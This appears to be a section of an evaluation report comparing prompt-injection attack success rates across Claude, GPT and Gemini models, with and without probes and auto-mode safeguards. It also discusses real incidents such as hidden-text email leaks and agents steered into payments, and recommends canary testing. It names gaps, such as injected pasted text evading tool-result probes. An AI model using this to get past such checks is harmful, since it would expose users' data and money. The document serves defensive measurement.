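A team testing its own email assistant should also report the number of invalid runs in each condition and, if attackers can retry, the ASR after 10 and 100 attempts. Anyone repeating the test should run it without the defence first. If their baseline falls well outside 13.3% to 21.1%, their setup differs in some way, and they should find the difference before turning the defence on.

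## Checking test results against deployed products

A company that buys a finished AI product often can't retrain the model or switch off the vendor's safeguards, so it can't run many of the tests described so far. It has to rely on system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models), reports of attacks against real products, and its own tests after installation.

### Four tests of Claude Opus 5

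Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives unusually full details of its injection tests.

| Test | Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 28 scenarios: coding, computer use and other tools | 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models | Up to 15 | None on Claude |
| Coding | 40 scenarios | Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, tuned on earlier models | 200 per scenario | Off, then probes |
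| Computer use | 14 scenarios with a graphical interface | Shade, tuned on these scenarios | 200 per scenario | Off, then probes |
| Browser use | 129 web environments, run in the product Claude Cowork | Professional red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) | 10 per scenario | Off, then auto mode |

Probes are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Auto mode combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

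Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself, though outsiders supplied some of the attacks. Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several developers built the benchmark together. It follows on from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

On that benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 5.5% chance against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the chances were 0.2% and 0.5%. The attacks were written for other models, so 2.0% measures how well existing attacks transfer to Opus 5, and someone who attacked it directly might do better.

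The coding test has a similar weakness. Anthropic lists it among its tests against adaptive attackers, but Shade learned to attack these scenarios on older models before Anthropic used Shade on the new ones. In the computer-use test, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases.

### Whether the safeguards work on every model

Anthropic ran the last three tests on four of its models, with and without safeguards, which makes them a test of defence transfer. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning on:

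| Model | Coding: no safeguards | Probes | R | Computer use: no safeguards | Probes | R | Browser: no safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.68 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 0.54 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.70 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.28 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 0.71 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.35 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.09 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 0.44 | 29.7% | 0% |

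In coding, the probes stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded against three of the models, but 9% of those against Mythos 5. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose on Mythos 5, from 8 to 11. Chance may explain some of this, since successful attacks on Mythos 5 fell from about 36 to 33 in 8,000 attempts. The probes still helped Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which were about as resistant as Mythos 5. This is evidence against the explanation that the probes did poorly on Mythos 5 because only subtle attacks succeed against a very resistant model.

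The probes helped less in computer use than in coding for every model except Mythos 5. Auto mode was much more consistent. The browser agents' undefended rates ranged from 0.93% to 31.5%, and auto mode brought them all to 0.08% or less. This is good evidence that a safeguard can carry over from one model to another, at least among models from one developer. But the red-teamers refined their attacks against the model, and Anthropic doesn't report a search for attacks against auto mode itself, like the one Nasr and colleagues ran against detectors.

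Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so many customers will use it with the probes but without auto mode. The browser results don't cover that setting, because Anthropic tested Cowork only with no safeguards and with auto mode. The tables also don't include benign utility, so they don't show how often auto mode blocks a legitimate action.

The results for Mythos 5 show that one kind of test can be a poor predictor of another. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.45% of coding attempts and 29.7% of browser attempts. The attackers also differed, so the browser may not fully explain the gap. Reasoning can also have opposite effects in different tests. Turning it on lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 without safeguards from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

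Anthropic had earlier tested safeguards for its Chrome extension on four older models, using an internal attacker that combined known techniques. The old safeguards had an R of 0.05 to 0.22, and the improved ones 0.80 to 0.86. On Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. Opus 4.8's higher rate without safeguards, 31.5%, doesn't show that the newer model is worse, because the two models faced different attackers.

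### Newer Claude models and pasted text

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) simply describes the model as more resistant.

The card's summary also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. These seem to be instructions in pasted text. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that resistance improved for web pages and tools but got worse for text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also lists pasted text in user messages as one area where the model behaves differently from Opus 5.

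If an employee pastes a supplier's email into the chat and asks for a summary, the supplier's words arrive as part of the user's message. Probes that inspect only tool results would miss them, and the model may be more likely to treat them as the user's own instructions. This is the surface mismatch that Wang described, and a company that read only the headline results could overlook it.

Smaller models in the same family can also have different weaknesses. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly because of its results in graphical computer use.

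These differences are a reason not to apply one model's figure to its successor. According to The Decoder, Fable 5 had a 2.8% attack success rate after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. A company using Fable 5.2 would need a new measurement, preferably in its own harness.

### OpenAI's and Google's models

OpenAI has changed what it reports from one system card to the next. VentureBeat notes that the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. It gave a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of an attack success rate.

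In August, OpenAI added more injection results to its GPT-5.6 card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the average attack success rates in the indirect tests. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives Gray Swan results for the same three models, and the order is reversed:

| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
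| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the safest of the three in OpenAI's tests and by far the least safe on the benchmark. The attacks and tasks differed, so both results can be correct, but a buyer would favour Luna or reject it depending on which table they read.

The direct attacks in OpenAI's August results came from GPT-Red, and Sol failed on only about 0.05% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes GPT-Red as an automated attacker, trained by self-play, that finds weaknesses so OpenAI can fix them before release. If a developer trains a model against an attacker and then tests it with the same attacker, we should expect a low failure rate, and that rate is weaker evidence of how the model would handle attackers who work differently.

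*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports robustness scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, but it takes them from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. If robustness means the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rates are 2.87% and 4.20%. Compared with the GPT-5.6 results, Sol appears to have improved and Luna to have got worse, but the comparison is valid only if OpenAI used the same test both times.

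OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its stronger model, as "significantly more robust" to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can't use that ranking to estimate how often an attack on its own assistant would work. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the card's alignment section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The caution was about a different kind of test, but it applies to injection as well.

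*FrontierBreach* is a benchmark from PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with one of the defences in earlier tables. It uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and attack chains from real incidents. The company says this is the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss. If this claim is right, though, the attacks in the other benchmarks failed because they were too weak.

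### Which figures can be compared

| Comparison | Fair? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (3.70%) and Opus 4.8 (31.5%), browser, no safeguards | Yes | Same environments, harness and number of attempts |
| Opus 5 (2.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%), Gray Swan | Mostly | Same attacks, but Sol may have had extra safeguards |
| Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gray Swan | No | Competitors had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro directly |
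| Opus 5 in coding (0.56%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests (3.77%) | No | Different tasks, attackers and scoring |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77%) and GPT-6 Sol (2.87%) | Unclear | OpenAI may have changed the test |

The second comparison is the most useful for someone choosing between companies. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, but it tested the other models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would have helped Sol, so they can't explain why it did worse.

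The size of the gap depends on the number of attempts. Sol's rate was ten times that of Opus 5 at 15 attempts and about fifteen times at one attempt (3.1% against 0.2%). Both ratios are rough because the benchmark has only 28 scenarios. Opus 5's small lead over Mythos 5, which had a rate of 2.6%, could easily be noise.

### OpenAI on living with the problem

OpenAI's December 2025 post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* concerns a browser agent that clicks and types for the user. OpenAI acknowledges that such an agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more, and describes how it uses automated attackers to find and patch weaknesses before criminals exploit them. The Decoder summarises OpenAI's position that month as an admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

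OpenAI's statement is compatible with Opus 5's perfect browser result, although The Decoder contrasts the two. Auto mode stopped a particular set of attacks in 129 environments, while OpenAI was talking about every attack that anyone might invent. OpenAI's view is close to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's, but they argue from cases that an agent cannot tell apart, while OpenAI argues from experience with a product.

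By March 2026, OpenAI was focusing more on limiting the damage when an attack gets through. Blockchain News describes one mechanism, Safe Url, which checks for attempts to send sensitive conversation data to a third party. If it finds one, the product shows the user what it would send and blocks the action unless the user confirms. The check covers Atlas, Deep Research, Canvas and ChatGPT's apps.

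Safe Url enforces a policy, so a tester has to check whether data leaked, not whether the model followed the injection. Like Progent, it relies on users to read each request before they approve it. It would not stop harm without a leak, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described live web campaigns aimed at AI agents. It tested 26 models, and 4 of them (15%) made the payment the attacker wanted. That figure doesn't measure how often an attempt or a page visit leads to a payment. The other 22 models may still be vulnerable, since a model that refuses once may pay on another try or in another harness.

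Google has measured how often injections appear on the public web. Such counts show that attackers are interested and what they want, but they don't give a success rate. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly

S = N × v × p

where N is the number of pages with planted text, v is the average number of times an agent reads each page, and p is the chance that a reading ends with the attacker's goal achieved. A scan of the web estimates only N. Ten thousand planted pages that no agent ever opens do no harm, whereas one page that agents read a million times would produce 1,000 successes even if p were only 0.1%.

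Early live attacks may also be crude, in which case resisting them shows about as much as passing a static test with old templates. Attackers have little reason to work harder while few agents can make payments, and they can improve their text quickly once the rewards grow. Anthropic points out that a single planted page can compromise any agent that reads it, so an attacker can spread the work of writing a better attack over many victims.

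Reports of flaws in named products are stronger evidence that real systems can fail. Cross describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. A crafted email with hidden text could make Copilot leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, a framework for building agents, that let an injection run unauthorised code. The flaws were in how the framework connected the model's output to tools, so testing the model alone would not have found them.

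In late August 2026, Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) drew attention to a researcher's report of steering Anthropic's deployed coding agent. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a result of no successful attacks with auto mode, but that result came from browser tasks in Claude Cowork, so the report doesn't contradict it. For coding, Anthropic published results with the probes but not with auto mode, and attackers still succeeded at least once in 4 of 40 scenarios.

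Anthropic argues in the Opus 5 card that its tests give attackers advantages that real ones usually lack. Attackers in the tests can tune their attacks on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. This argument is fair for a private assistant inside a company, but less convincing for a coding agent that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise on their own copy until an attack works.

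Reports of successful attacks on deployed products can't establish how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many attempts failed before each reported success or how many other successes went unreported. They are most useful for finding attack routes that the tests left out.

### Testing again after release

Developers now replace models so often that a test result can be out of date within weeks. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. It followed with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which includes a section on prompt injection, on 7 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Anthropic released cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September.

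Safeguards also change while the model stays the same. In May, VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.8 card, reported that safeguards cut the browser agent's attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, or to zero with reasoning off. In July, Anthropic gave the same undefended rate for Opus 4.8, but 0.08% with auto mode, whether reasoning was on or off. Anthropic may have improved the safeguards or tested a different combination of them. Either way, a customer still relying on the May figure in July would have had an outdated estimate.

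An upgrade can also make an agent easier to attack. Moving a browser agent from Sonnet 5 to the newer Opus 5 would raise the attack success rate without defences from 0.93% to 3.70%. Neither model failed in Anthropic's tests with auto mode on, so the upgrade would matter mainly to customers who use the model in a harness without that protection.

A canary test is a practical way for a company to notice such changes. The team sets up a test account with no real data, plants injections in each channel the agent reads, and checks whether the agent carries out the harmless action they call for, such as writing to a test address. The team repeats the same set of tests after every update to the model, harness or safeguards. The set should include pasted text, and some ordinary tasks to show whether the update has made the agent less useful.

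If an update raises the attack success rate to 1%, the team needs about 300 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack succeed. The canaries are a static test once written, so the team should add new attacks regularly, especially from incident reports.

Anthropic has used a live bug bounty, in which participants attack its latest model directly. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card. Because participants adapt their attacks to the current model, the results would be a useful check on the coding test, whose attacker had learned on older models.

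### What outside evaluators can see

A customer can usually measure only how often attacks succeed against the finished product. Calculating R also requires running the same attacks with the safeguards off, which normally requires the developer's help. Anthropic could turn the safeguards off for Claude but not for its competitors' models, so the Gray Swan comparison mixes models without safeguards with ones that may have extra protection.

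Government institutes can examine attacks and models more closely than ordinary customers can. AISI and CAISI helped build the Gray Swan benchmark, which probably gives them access to attacks and transcripts that are too dangerous to publish. AISI also tested Opus 5's cyber capabilities and alignment for the system card.

An evaluator with access to a model may not have tested its resistance to injection. Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design among the outside testers of Opus 5.5, but as general testers of the model. Readers of a system card should therefore check who ran the injection tests, and whether those testers could turn off the safeguards, choose their own attacks and publish their findings.
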